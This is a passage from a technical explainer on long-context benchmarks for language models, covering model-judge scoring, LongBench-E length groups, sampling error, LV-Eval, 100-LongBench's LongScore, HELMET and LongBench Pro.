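| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.4 | 3.1 |

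The small Llama-3.1-8B scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on ROUGE-L, and a model with a billion parameters is close behind. The judge scores GPT-4o more than twice as high as Llama-3.1-8B and over ten times as high as the smallest model.

Varying how much of a book one model reads is a way to check the judge without comparing different models. Yen and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise the novels from only the first 8,000 tokens, about 5% of a typical book. Such a summary can't cover most of the plot, and the judge-based score reflected this much more clearly than ROUGE-L did. When GPT-4o had 128,000 tokens instead, its judge-based score rose from 13.6 to 32.9, while its ROUGE-L rose only from 15.9 to 17.0.

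Yen and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with those of people and found good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall. These values only measure agreement on whether one text supports another. People rating a summary as a whole might give the identity of the murderer more weight than a minor detail, but the metric counts each as one claim.

### What a judge costs and where it can go wrong

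Using a model as a judge adds relatively little to the cost of a long-context test, even when it makes many judgments. HELMET covers 59 models at five input lengths, so 100 NarrativeQA questions could require 29,500 judgments. For each one, the judge reads only a question and two short answers, while the model being tested may have read 128,000 tokens. Judging summaries takes more steps, but the judge still doesn't read the novel being summarized.

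Bias is harder to deal with. A judge may favour answers that are longer, in its own style or from related models. HELMET's method leaves less room for this than asking which of two summaries is better, because the judge makes narrow decisions and compares each output with a gold answer. The results also show no obvious favouritism. GPT-4o judged the summaries, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than the August version of GPT-4o on both novels and legal documents (58.3 against 53.5). This doesn't rule out bias, since Gemini's lead could have been larger with an unbiased judge.

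The three judges that Ho and colleagues tested differed widely in how well they agreed with people, and even GPT-5.6 Sol made some mistakes in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. A difference of one or two points between models can therefore depend on the choice of judge.

A new version of a model judge can change scores even when the answers haven't changed, a problem F1 doesn't have. Yen and colleagues use a fixed version of GPT-4o, which keeps the scores in their own study comparable. But a company can withdraw a commercial model, and later researchers would then have to score new models with a different judge. They could also rescore the old answers if the original team had saved them, and Yen and colleagues planned to publish their models' outputs.

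A judge that sees only the gold answer also grades against any errors in it, and Ho and colleagues found that such errors are common. Similarly, if a model's summary mentions a true event that the gold summary leaves out, the judge counts the sentence as unsupported and precision falls.

Giving the judge more of the source can help, as book summaries did in the LiteraryQA experiments. Giving it the whole novel would be more thorough, but judging would then take about as much compute as answering, and the judge would need the same ability that the benchmark is supposed to test.

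### Why HELMET still uses an overlap score for En.QA

Yen and colleagues use the judge for some tasks but kept ROUGE F1 for InfiniteBench's En.QA because its answers are mostly names. A name has fewer acceptable wordings than an explanation of a character's motives, so a judge would improve the scoring less. HELMET's two worked examples also show the model how short an answer should be, which limits the penalty for extra words.

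This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't remove all of F1's faults. An answer that names the wrong member of a family still gets partial credit for the right surname. A team that reuses HELMET's metric for En.QA with a different prompt should check a sample of the answers by hand, or score the same outputs with a model judge and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

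## How LongBench-E's length groups change comparisons

A single average combines short inputs with long ones, so even a better scoring rule doesn't show how length affects a model's performance. Bai and colleagues therefore made a second version of their benchmark, LongBench-E, which reports separate scores for short, medium and long inputs. Separating the scores changes their main comparison, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k leading ChatGLM2-6B-32k by seven points on short inputs but falling slightly behind on the longest.

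### Two ways of sampling

For the ordinary LongBench, Bai and colleagues drew items at random from the source datasets. This keeps each dataset's natural mix of lengths, which is closer to real use, but one range of lengths can dominate a dataset. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested five methods of improving long-context performance in *100-LongBench* and broke down the LongBench scores by length. Scores varied with length within the same dataset, and a model's average was usually close to its score in the most common range. For MultiNews that range is 0-4k, so the average on that dataset reveals little about performance on longer inputs.

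For LongBench-E, Bai and colleagues sampled by length instead, aiming for similar numbers of items in three groups: 0-4k, 4k-8k and more than 8k words. According to the GitHub documentation, the word count covers the question, the context and the stored answers.

LongBench-E includes 13 of the 21 datasets. It leaves out all the Chinese ones and NarrativeQA, MuSiQue and QMSum, which are among the four longest English datasets on average. These three probably had too few short items to fill the first group. Sampling by length can greatly change a dataset. LCC, the single-file code task, averages only 1,235 words in LongBench, but in LongBench-E it has 100 items of more than 8,000 words.

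Most datasets have 100 items in each group. The exceptions in the longest group are MultiNews with 94, Qasper with 24 and the English MultiFieldQA with 13. Each group's overall score is a macro-average over the six task categories, so each category has the same weight in every group.

### Reading the level and the slope

Bai and colleagues suggest judging a model's long-context ability by the slope of its scores across the three groups. A steep fall indicates that the model has trouble with longer text. The table shows six of their eight models.

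| Model | 0-4k | 4k-8k | 8k+ | Change from first to last | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 51.5 | 47.4 | 42.4 | −9.1 | −17.7% |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 44.2 | 43.4 | 43.1 | −1.1 | −2.5% |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 36.9 | 35.3 | 34.5 | −2.4 | −6.5% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 37.3 | 32.3 | 29.6 | −7.7 | −20.6% |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 35.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 | −6.3 | −17.5% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 33.1 | 28.5 | 25.5 | −7.6 | −23.0% |

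The text of the LongBench paper reports a 4% relative drop for ChatGLM2-6B-32k, but the scores in its table imply 2.5%, a difference too large to be rounding. The other two drops it reports, 7% for LongChat and 17% for GPT-3.5, roughly match the table.

The change in a model's score across length groups is informative only together with the score itself. LongChat's score falls much less than GPT-3.5's, but it is still eight points lower on the longest inputs. A model that got every question wrong would show no drop at all. LongChat comes close to this on PassageCount, where it scores 0.0, 0.1 and 0.0 in the three length groups.

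A model's score can also stay flat across length groups because the model never receives the extra text. Llama2-7B's window holds only about 3,000 English words, so it receives about the same amount of text in the second and third groups. Its score drops by only 0.9 points between them, while GPT-3.5's drops by 5.0.

Comparing models only by their scores on long inputs can also mislead. ChatGLM2-6B-32k is ChatGLM2-6B with further training on longer texts, which Bai and colleagues report improved the LongBench score by 62%. In LongBench-E, the 32k version leads the original by 17.6 points on the longest inputs and by 11.1 on the shortest, so most of its advantage is not specific to inputs of more than 4,000 words. Almost five of the 11.1 points come from the synthetic tasks, mainly passage retrieval, where the 32k version scores 85.0 on short inputs and the original 22.2.

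The length groups also reveal differences between models that score similarly on short inputs. LongChat and Vicuna are both based on Llama2-7B, and their scores differ by 0.4 points in the shortest group. In the longest group, LongChat leads by 4.9 points, and Vicuna scores no higher than Llama2-7B-chat, even though Vicuna's context window is four times as long.

### Where GPT-3.5 loses its lead

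On the English and code tasks of the ordinary LongBench, GPT-3.5 leads ChatGLM2-6B-32k by 44.0 to 40.9. In LongBench-E, GPT-3.5 leads by 51.5 to 44.2 on inputs of up to 4,000 words, but ChatGLM2 leads by 43.1 to 42.4 on inputs above 8,000 words. An average over mixed lengths would rarely show this reversal. If every dataset contained only items from these two length groups, GPT-3.5 would still lead overall as long as at least about 9% of the items were from the shorter group.

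The next table breaks the change down by category.

| Category | GPT-3.5: 0-4k | GPT-3.5: 8k+ | Change | ChatGLM2-32k: 0-4k | ChatGLM2-32k: 8k+ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document questions | 51.6 | 44.8 | −6.8 | 39.4 | 40.4 | +1.0 |
| Multi-document questions | 57.2 | 37.2 | −20.0 | 43.7 | 34.3 | −9.4 |
| Summarisation | 29.1 | 25.5 | −3.6 | 31.0 | 26.4 | −4.6 |
| Few-shot learning | 61.3 | 67.8 | +6.5 | 55.4 | 62.1 | +6.7 |
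| Synthetic tasks | 54.4 | 33.9 | −20.5 | 44.0 | 43.0 | −1.0 |
| Code completion | 55.4 | 45.1 | −10.3 | 51.7 | 52.4 | +0.7 |

GPT-3.5 loses about 20 points each on multi-document questions and synthetic tasks, but it gains 6.5 points on few-shot learning. Its score falls from 49.8 to 23.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 99.0 to 66.7 on passage retrieval.

On the longest inputs, GPT-3.5 is still ahead in three categories: single-document questions, multi-document questions and few-shot learning. ChatGLM2 leads overall because it is 9.1 points ahead on synthetic tasks and 7.3 ahead on code. Leaving out either category puts GPT-3.5 back in the lead, by 1.0 point without the synthetic tasks and by 0.6 without code. So the overall result doesn't mean that ChatGLM2 was generally better at reading long documents.

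### How much of this could be chance

GPT-3.5's score on the English MultiFieldQA rises from 43.0 in the middle group to 61.8 in the longest. Longer documents are unlikely to make questions easier. The longest group has only 13 items, so a different 13 could have given a very different score.

The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary from one random sample of questions to another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. If answers score either 0 or 100 and half are right, the standard deviation is 50. Partial credit, as in F1, makes it smaller. LongBench's published results don't include standard deviations, so the estimates below assume 40 points for every dataset. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way.

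| Items | Example | Standard error of one score | 95% margin for a difference between two models, unpaired | The same, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | MultiFieldQA-en, 8k+ | 11.1 | 31 | 22 |
| 24 | Qasper, 8k+ | 8.2 | 23 | 16 |
| 100 | most datasets in each group | 4.0 | 11 | 8 |
| 200 | most datasets in LongBench | 2.8 | 8 | 6 |

The margins for the smallest groups are probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers and found that intervals of this kind understate the uncertainty in small samples. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If several of the 24 Qasper questions concern the same paper, the margins understate the uncertainty even more, because related questions provide less information than questions about separate papers.

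The last column assumes a paired comparison, which uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point difference is stronger evidence. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each question and then works out how much those differences vary. In Miller's version,

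SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2·*r*·SE(A)·SE(B)),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. The table uses *r* = 0.5. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the smaller the error.

A paired test would need the score for every question, and Bai and colleagues published only averages. Both models would also need to have answered the same items, which isn't certain here. On TREC, which has 100 items in each length group, GPT-3.5 scored 57.7, 71.7 and 75.3, while the other seven models all have whole-number scores. The decimals could come from partial credit for outputs that contain several labels, or Bai and colleagues may have scored GPT-3.5 on a different number of items.

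Running the models again wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from which questions are in the sample. LongBench uses greedy decoding, so a model should give nearly the same answers each time. Wang gives the example of two models that each give the same answers on every run and get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. The second isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

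Pairing doesn't help when comparing one model's scores in two length groups, because the groups contain different questions. For GPT-3.5's rise on MultiFieldQA, the middle group has 70 items and the longest has 13, so the standard error is √(40²/70 + 40²/13), or about 12 points. The 95% margin is about 24 points, so chance could account for the whole 18.8-point rise. ChatGLM2-6B-32k and LongChat also rise by more than 11 points, but this isn't independent evidence that long documents are easier, because all three models answered the same 13 questions, which may have been easy ones.

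MultiFieldQA's 13 questions in the longest group make up half of one category, or a twelfth of the macro-average. Changing one of those answers from wrong to right therefore adds 0.64 points to a model's overall score for that group, compared with only 0.08 for a HotpotQA answer. ChatGLM2's lead of 0.7 points is about as large as the effect of one MultiFieldQA answer.

The leader still changes without MultiFieldQA. If Qasper alone represents single-document questions, ChatGLM2 leads on the longest inputs by 40.3 to 39.6. The lead hardly changes because GPT-3.5 is ahead by almost the same amount on both datasets. But ChatGLM2's fall grows from 1.1 points to 3.0, and GPT-3.5's from 9.1 to 11.0, so much of the flatness in ChatGLM2's line comes from 13 MultiFieldQA questions.

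The standard error of the overall score follows from the errors of the datasets:

SE² = Σ *w*ᵢ²·40²/*n*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of items in dataset *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight, 1/18 for each few-shot dataset and 1/12 for the others. This gives about 1.1 points for the shortest group and 1.5 for the longest. For a paired comparison with *r* = 0.5, the 95% margins are about 2.2 and 3.0 points.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin |
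|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's lead at 0-4k | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| ChatGLM2-32k's lead at 8k+ | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Shift towards ChatGLM2-32k between the groups | 8.0 | 3.8 |

ChatGLM2 clearly caught up with GPT-3.5 as the inputs grew longer, but the results don't show that it pulled ahead. Without pairing, the margin would widen to about 5.3 points, and the shift would still be well outside it. These figures depend on the assumed spread and account only for sampling error, not for other differences between the groups.

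### What else changes with length

Each length group contains different questions, and those with longer inputs may be harder. In 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, a question that needs facts from four articles will tend to have a longer input than one that needs two, so the longest group may contain more questions with many steps. Seven of the eight models score lower on this dataset in the longest group than in the middle one. On HotpotQA, where every question has two steps, GPT-3.5's score falls by only 2.1 points between the same groups, and three weaker models score higher in the longest group. These results are consistent with harder questions lowering scores in the longest group, but they don't prove it.

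*LongBench v2*, which also has three length groups, warns against comparing one model's scores across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of tasks. It recommends comparing different models within each group instead. Human reviewers, for example, got 47.2% right on texts under 32,000 words, 59.1% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words and 53.7% on longer ones. People don't read better when a text is longer, so the questions in the shortest group must have been harder for them in some other way.

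LongBench-E has less of this problem because every length group includes all 13 datasets with the same weights, but the questions within a dataset can still differ in difficulty between groups. The eight-point change in the gap between GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM2 is therefore better evidence than the change in either model's own score, because harder questions in the longest group would affect both models. This comparison could still mislead if harder questions hurt one model more than the other.

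In few-shot learning, longer inputs often help because they contain more solved examples. TREC items contain between 100 and 600 examples and average 5,177 words, or about 15 words per example. A 4,000-word input therefore has roughly 270 examples, and an 8,000-word input has roughly 540. Since TREC has 50 question types, inputs in the shortest group have at most about five examples of each type on average, while those in the longest have 11 or more. Between these two groups, GPT-3.5's TREC score rises from 57.7 to 75.3 and ChatGLM2's from 56.0 to 71.0.

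These few-shot gains offset part of the decline on other tasks. If few-shot scores had stayed the same, ChatGLM2's overall score would have fallen by 2.2 points instead of 1.1, and GPT-3.5's by 10.2 instead of 9.1.

Middle truncation also affects some models more than others. GPT-3.5's 16,000-token window holds about 12,000 English words, while ChatGLM2's 32,000-token window holds about 24,000. A 10,000-word item fits in both windows, but GPT-3.5 loses part of a 15,000-word item, and in passage retrieval the missing part may contain the answer.

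Code reaches the limit at a lower word count, because counting words by spaces underestimates its length. The line `total[i]=price*(1+tax)` has no spaces, so it counts as one word, but it can take about a dozen tokens. A program of 8,000 words may be far too long for GPT-3.5. This could explain why GPT-3.5's code score falls by 10.3 points while ChatGLM2's rises slightly.

ChatGLM2's lead on the longest inputs comes mainly from synthetic tasks and code, so its larger window may explain much of that lead. A larger window helps with long documents, but that is different from making better use of text that both models receive. Running ChatGLM2 with inputs cut to 16,000 tokens would help separate the two effects.

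### What the longest group can show about newer models

An input of 8,000 English words is roughly 10,700 tokens, or 8% of a 128,000-token window and about 1% of a million-token one. *QUOKA* (2026), a paper on processing long prompts faster, reports that LongBench inputs average 12,000 tokens and the longest exceed 60,000. The longest are probably from NarrativeQA, which LongBench-E leaves out. The "8k+" group has no upper limit, so a single score covers inputs just above 8,000 words and any that are several times longer.

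For a model with a window of 128,000 tokens or more, a good score in this group shows that it can handle moderately long inputs, but gives almost no evidence of how it handles inputs near the limit of its window. A steep fall would be more informative, because truncation should rarely cause it and a model that struggles at 15,000 tokens is unlikely to do well at 100,000. Yang and colleagues go further and call LongBench unsuitable for models with windows this long.

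Old token limits can shorten the prompts further. LongBench's official code includes a limit of 31,500 tokens for models with 32,000-token windows, and *Recursive Sparse Attention* still used it for its LongBench tests in November 2026. All the prompts then fit within the length on which Qwen3-4B was trained, so the model ran without an extended window. Keeping this limit for a model with a 128,000-token window removes text that the model could have processed.

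Passage retrieval accounts for 2.7 of the 9.1 points that GPT-3.5 lost, but this task has also become too easy for newer models. In *DropKV* (2026), the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 100 on it in the ordinary LongBench, so it makes no mistakes at any length there.

Passage retrieval is still useful for testing memory compression. In *NestedKV* (2026), Qwen3-4B scores 100 with its full KV cache. With 95% of the cache removed, its score ranges from 4 to 75 depending on the compression method.

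Length groups can also show whether a method has compressed anything. Yang and colleagues point out that some methods keep a fixed number of tokens, which may be more than a short input contains. A method that keeps 4,000 tokens doesn't compress a typical MultiNews item, so the dataset's average combines compressed and uncompressed inputs. Memory failures create a similar problem. In *NestedKV*'s trial of an older compression method on 200 LongBench-E items, 96 runs ran out of memory. The paper reports these failures separately instead of scoring them as zero, so the method's score of 23.51 probably comes mostly from the shorter items.

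The groups in LongBench v2 suit current context windows better. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 96,000 English words, enough for every text in the first group and much of the second. Texts in the third group, above 128,000 words, still need truncation. In that group, Qwen2.5-72B leads the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 41.7 to 40.2, although GPT-4o is ahead in both shorter groups. But the third group has only 108 questions, so this lead amounts to about two answers. When both models are prompted to reason first, GPT-4o leads in the third group by 47.7 to 39.8.

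## Tests that keep the question and change the length

LongBench-E's length groups contain different questions, so a drop in scores from one group to the next may be partly due to harder questions. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) raises the same problem with LongBench v2, which uses real documents whose length and difficulty can't be varied separately. A cleaner experiment is to ask the same question several times and change only the amount of text around the evidence.

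Keeping the question the same while changing the input length also helps separate a model's long-input ability from its baseline ability, which is how well it does the same task when the input is short. A model that scores 60 at 128,000 tokens may be good with long inputs, or it may just be good at the task. Yang and colleagues designed 100-LongBench to separate these two abilities.

### Three ways of setting the length

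One way to lengthen a test without changing the question is to keep the evidence and add distractors. For HELMET's questions about Wikipedia passages, Yen and colleagues fill the target length with the passages that a search program ranks as most relevant to the question among those that don't contain the answer. For a question about a city's water board, such a passage might describe another city's water board, while a random one might describe a football club. Because the researchers add the most relevant passages first, each increase in length adds distractors that are easier to dismiss. On three of the four datasets, they also test the answer passage at six evenly spaced positions.

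A program can also generate a longer input, such as a longer list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues did this to compare shorter and longer versions of some InfiniteBench tasks. Scores were generally lower on the longer inputs, and they concluded that the models accept such inputs but use them much less effectively.

That is a fair reading for a hidden pass key, because the model has to find and copy the same kind of number at every length. It is less safe for tasks where a longer input also means more work. Finding the median of 10,000 numbers takes more comparisons than finding the median of 1,000. In a task like Math.Calc, where the model writes a running total, the score would fall sharply with length even if the model handled each step equally well. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, but only a 0.005% chance of finishing 10,000.

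The third way is to cut a long document down. The text stays natural, but the cut may remove the evidence.

### LV-Eval: the same questions at five lengths

In LV-Eval, Yuan and colleagues used distractors to ask the same questions at five lengths (16k, 32k, 64k, 128k and 256k), counted in words for English and characters for Chinese. For most datasets, they started with the documents that contain the evidence, added documents that belong to other questions from the same source until they reached the target length, and shuffled them all.

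In six of the 11 datasets, the texts also contain invented facts that resemble the evidence. GPT-4 wrote these, and annotators corrected any that contradicted the original. In one example, the evidence is about Albert Einstein and the added sentence describes an Italian astronomer named Albert Beverley.

The paper's 1,729 question-answer pairs each come with five texts, which makes 8,645 test items. But 400 of the pairs repeat two questions, one in English and one in Chinese, with the evidence at 200 different positions, so there are 1,331 distinct questions.

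The table shows averages over the 11 datasets for four models, calculated from the published dataset scores. Gradient is the version of Llama 3 with a million-token window.

| Model | Window in tokens | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 128,000 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,000 | 37.7 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 15.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 32,000 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
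| Gradient (Llama-3-8B) | 1,048,000 | 22.6 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 12.1 |

ChatGLM3 leads Gradient by eight points at 16k and trails it by almost six at 128k. The questions are the same at both lengths, so the reversal can't be due to harder questions. Truncation can explain it, since ChatGLM3's window holds only a fraction of the longer texts. The two repeated questions also have a large effect, as Gradient's lead at 128k shrinks to two points without the two datasets that contain them.

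Llama-3.1-70B loses 11.5 points between 64k and 128k. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a failure within the model's advertised window of 128,000 tokens. But 128,000 English words are about 170,000 tokens, so middle truncation removed part of the English texts. The sharpest fall, from 50.7 to 5.3, was on a Chinese dataset, where truncation probably removed less of the text.

### 100-LongBench and LongScore

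Yang and colleagues also add distractors, but their program can build an item of any chosen length. For a question about a single document, it picks one article at random as the source of the answer. It then adds articles from similar datasets until the total is just under the target length, and shuffles them. The prompt can specify which passage the question is about, which makes the distractors easier to ignore than in LV-Eval.

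The benchmark has eight tasks. Two involve answering questions about one or several documents and two involve writing summaries, and a model judge scores all four. The passage retrieval and passage counting tasks resemble LongBench's. Another task contains three hidden pairs of codes, linked so that the value of one pair is the key of the next. In the last task, four passages each contain an added sentence about how many stars a penguin counted, and the model must choose the option that lists the four numbers in order.

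Each task has 100 items at each of five lengths from 8k to 128k tokens. The program picks articles at random, so the questions probably differ between lengths. This is a weaker control than LV-Eval's, although random selection should keep the average difficulty similar.

To measure baseline ability, Yang and colleagues average a model's scores at three short lengths:

Base = (*S*₂ₖ + *S*₄ₖ + *S*₆ₖ) / 3.

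They chose these lengths because developers typically train models on inputs of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens before extending the window. LongScore at a longer length *l* is the relative change from that baseline:

LongScore(*l*) = (*S*ₗ − Base) / Base.

Here is the calculation for two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at 2k, 4k, 6k | 82, 80, 78 | 52, 50, 48 |
| Base | 80 | 50 |
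| Scores at 8k, 16k, 32k, 64k, 128k | 76, 72, 64, 56, 48 | 50, 49, 47, 45, 42 |
| Average of these five | 63.2 | 46.6 |
| LongScore at 128k | (48 − 80)/80 = −40% | (42 − 50)/50 = −16% |
| Average LongScore | −21.0% | −6.8% |

Model B has the better LongScore, but Model A scores higher at every length, so A is still the better choice for a 128,000-token document. LongScore measures how much of its ability a model keeps as the input gets longer, which helps developers check whether a method of extending the context window works.

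The average LongScore also adds no information to the average long-input score and the baseline, because it equals the first divided by the second, minus one. For Model A, that is 63.2/80 − 1 = −21%.

### The rankings that changed

Yang and colleagues tested eight open models. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Model | Base | Average, 8k to 128k | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.5 (1) | 52.6 (1) | −22.2% (2) |
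| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 (2) | 40.8 (3) | −31.1% (7) |
| Phi-3-medium | 57.4 (3) | 43.3 (2) | −24.7% (4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 (4) | 39.8 (4) | −30.7% (6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2 (5) | 34.8 (7) | −32.1% (8) |
| Phi-3-mini | 48.2 (6) | 36.8 (5) | −23.9% (3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 (7) | 36.4 (6) | −17.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 (8) | 20.5 (8) | −28.9% (5) |

The rankings by average score and by baseline are similar, which supports the complaint that ordinary averages mostly reflect baseline ability. LongScore changes the order considerably, moving Llama-3.1-8B from sixth to first and Qwen2.5-14B from third to seventh. Both Qwen models use YaRN to stretch a 32,000-token window to 128,000, so a steep fall is plausible.

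Llama-3.1-8B's first place is more doubtful. Its baseline of 44.0 is seven points below that of Llama-3.2-3B, a related model less than half its size. Something other than ability, such as the form of its answers, may have lowered its short-input scores. A low score on short inputs makes a model look better at long ones. If Llama-3.1-8B had matched the smaller model's baseline of 51.2, its LongScore would have been −29.0% and it would have come fifth.

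Yang and colleagues also recalculated published results on RULER, the benchmark of artificial tasks. By average score, the order was Llama-3.1-70B, Yi-34B, Phi-3-medium and LWM-7B. By LongScore, Yi moves ahead of Llama, and LWM moves ahead of Phi-3. The scores at 128k give the same order (77.3 for Yi, 66.6 for Llama, 65.0 for LWM and 46.1 for Phi-3), so reporting the score at the longest length would have been enough in this case.

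Another argument for LongScore is that it separates methods more clearly. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of extending a window, NTK and position interpolation (PI). NTK averaged 15.8 and PI 13.9, but their LongScores were −18.4% and −27.7%. The gap is wider mostly because LongScore divides by a baseline of about 19 and multiplies by 100, which makes every difference about five times larger, including those due to chance. PI scored slightly higher than NTK at every length except the longest, where it fell to 0.4 and NTK scored 12.9. The scores at each length show that failure better than either average does.

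### Weak models and remembered answers

A ratio becomes unstable when the baseline is small. With 100 items at a given length, one more correct answer raises LongScore at that length by 1.25 percentage points if the baseline is 80, and by 25 points if it is 4. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that LongScore can fluctuate a lot for models that are weak at the task.

Answers remembered from training can make LongScore understate how much worse a model reads long texts. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 30% of the questions. It answers 80% of the other questions correctly from a short text and 40% from a long one. Its accuracy on the other questions halves, but its total score falls from 86 to 58, a LongScore of −33%, because the remembered answers add 30 points to both scores.

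An experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows both problems. They tested five models on multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, once with the original wording and once after replacing names and phrases so that the models' memory would help less. The percentages are the same kind of ratio as LongScore, with 16k as the baseline.

| Model | Original, 16k → 256k | Change | Names replaced, 16k → 256k | Change |
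|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200k | 33.3 → 8.1 | −76% | 23.6 → 2.0 | −91% |
| LongChat-7B-32k | 19.5 → 6.4 | −67% | 11.6 → 2.4 | −80% |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 27.1 → 10.9 | −60% | 17.0 → 6.7 | −61% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 6.3 → 1.6 | −75% | 4.0 → 0.8 | −81% |
| Vicuna-7B-16k | 5.8 → 1.1 | −81% | 2.6 → 1.9 | −30% |

For four of the five models, the relative fall is larger after the replacement, as expected if memory had been hiding part of it, though the difference for ChatGLM3 is negligible. Vicuna's fall is smaller after the replacement and by far the smallest of the five. By this ratio Vicuna is the best model at long inputs, even though it is the weakest in the table. Its fall is small only because it could hardly answer any of the questions at 16k.

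Yi scored 6.1 on the altered questions when it received no text, which is three times its score with the longest input, 256,000 words.

100-LongBench tests the model on each question without the text and drops the question if the answer scores above a threshold. This removes much of the effect of memory, but the filter appears to run separately for each model, so two models may be scored on different questions. Dropping every question that any of the compared models can answer from memory would keep the sets identical.

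### Why a score can rise as the text gets longer

HELMET sets length in all three ways. The table shows how much the choice affects scores for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Task | How the input grows | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | more distractors | 73.9 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| Ordering passages by relevance | more passages to order | 86.9 | 68.5 | 50.0 |
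| Questions about long documents | less of the document cut | 41.8 | 50.8 | 59.3 |
| Summaries | less of the document cut | 28.3 | 38.9 | 43.2 |
| Classification from worked examples | more examples | 82.6 | 87.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all seven categories | | 65.5 | 66.2 | 64.8 |

GPT-4o's score on questions about long documents rises by 17.5 points between 8K and 128K tokens. Yen and colleagues shortened these documents by cutting text from the end, and half of InfiniteBench's En.QA novels are longer than 191,000 tokens. An 8K version contains about 4% of a novel of that length, so the evidence is usually missing. The higher score at 128K therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o reads long texts better than short ones. Yen and colleagues also say that longer inputs bring more information as well as more distraction.

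An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each answer depends on one passage, which is equally likely to be anywhere in a 191,000-token novel. When the passage is in the input, a model answers 90% of questions correctly at 8K and 60% at 128K. When the passage is not in the input, the model gets 30% right by guessing or from memory.

- At 8K, the passage is present 4% of the time, so the score is 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 30 = 32.
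- At 128K, it is present 67% of the time, so the score is 0.67 × 60 + 0.33 × 30 = 50.

The score rises by 18 points while the model's ability to find the answer falls by a third. An evaluator could separate the two effects by recording where the evidence is and comparing lengths only on questions whose evidence remains in every shortened version. The summarization tasks have the same problem.

LongScore would give strange results here. With 8K as the baseline, GPT-4o would get +42% on long-document questions at 128K, and Llama-3.1-8B, whose score rises from 25.2 to 43.2, would get +71%, even though GPT-4o scores at least nine points higher at every length.

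HELMET's overall average changes by less than a point between 8K and 128K because gains from longer documents and more examples offset a 37-point fall in passage ordering. That fall may reflect the extra work of comparing more passages. The clearest evidence about distraction comes from the Wikipedia questions, where GPT-4o loses only 3.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B loses 11.3.

### LongBench Pro

Adding distractors keeps the evidence but turns the text into an artificial collection of unrelated articles. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses real documents instead, but does not repeat questions across lengths. It has 1,500 items in English and Chinese, divided into six length groups of 8k, 16k, 32k, 64k, 128k and 256k tokens. A document can be up to 20% longer or shorter than its group's target. Each group has 250 items, with five per language for each of 25 tasks, so the mix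 of tasks is the same in every group.

Five leading models drafted the questions and answers, and people checked and corrected them. In an audit of 300 items, 97.3% of the answers were completely correct.

The metric depends on the task. Multiple-choice questions use accuracy. When the answer is a list, such as all the clauses that differ between two contracts, the program calculates F1 over list items instead of over words. A model that names three of four clauses and adds one wrong one scores 0.75, which is reasonable partial credit. Some tasks check whether the gold answer appears in the output, and others score how well the model puts items in order. A summary's score is half ROUGE-L and half semantic similarity, based on the best match among three reference summaries.

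Chen and colleagues tested 46 models. The table shows eight of them, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Advertised window | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1M | not tested | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | 272k | not tested | 72.6 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 1M | 56.1 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 160k | 51.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 256k | 43.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 128k | 40.3 | 51.1 |
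| MiniMax-Text-01 | 4M | 41.1 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128k | 21.1 | 20.1 |

Reasoning before answering adds 14 points to Claude's score and 16 to DeepSeek's, and both models were trained to do it. It doesn't help Llama-3.1-8B, which was only told to think step by step. The leading models also scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that require the whole document than on tasks that depend on one part. The tasks and metrics differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much harder it is to use a whole text.

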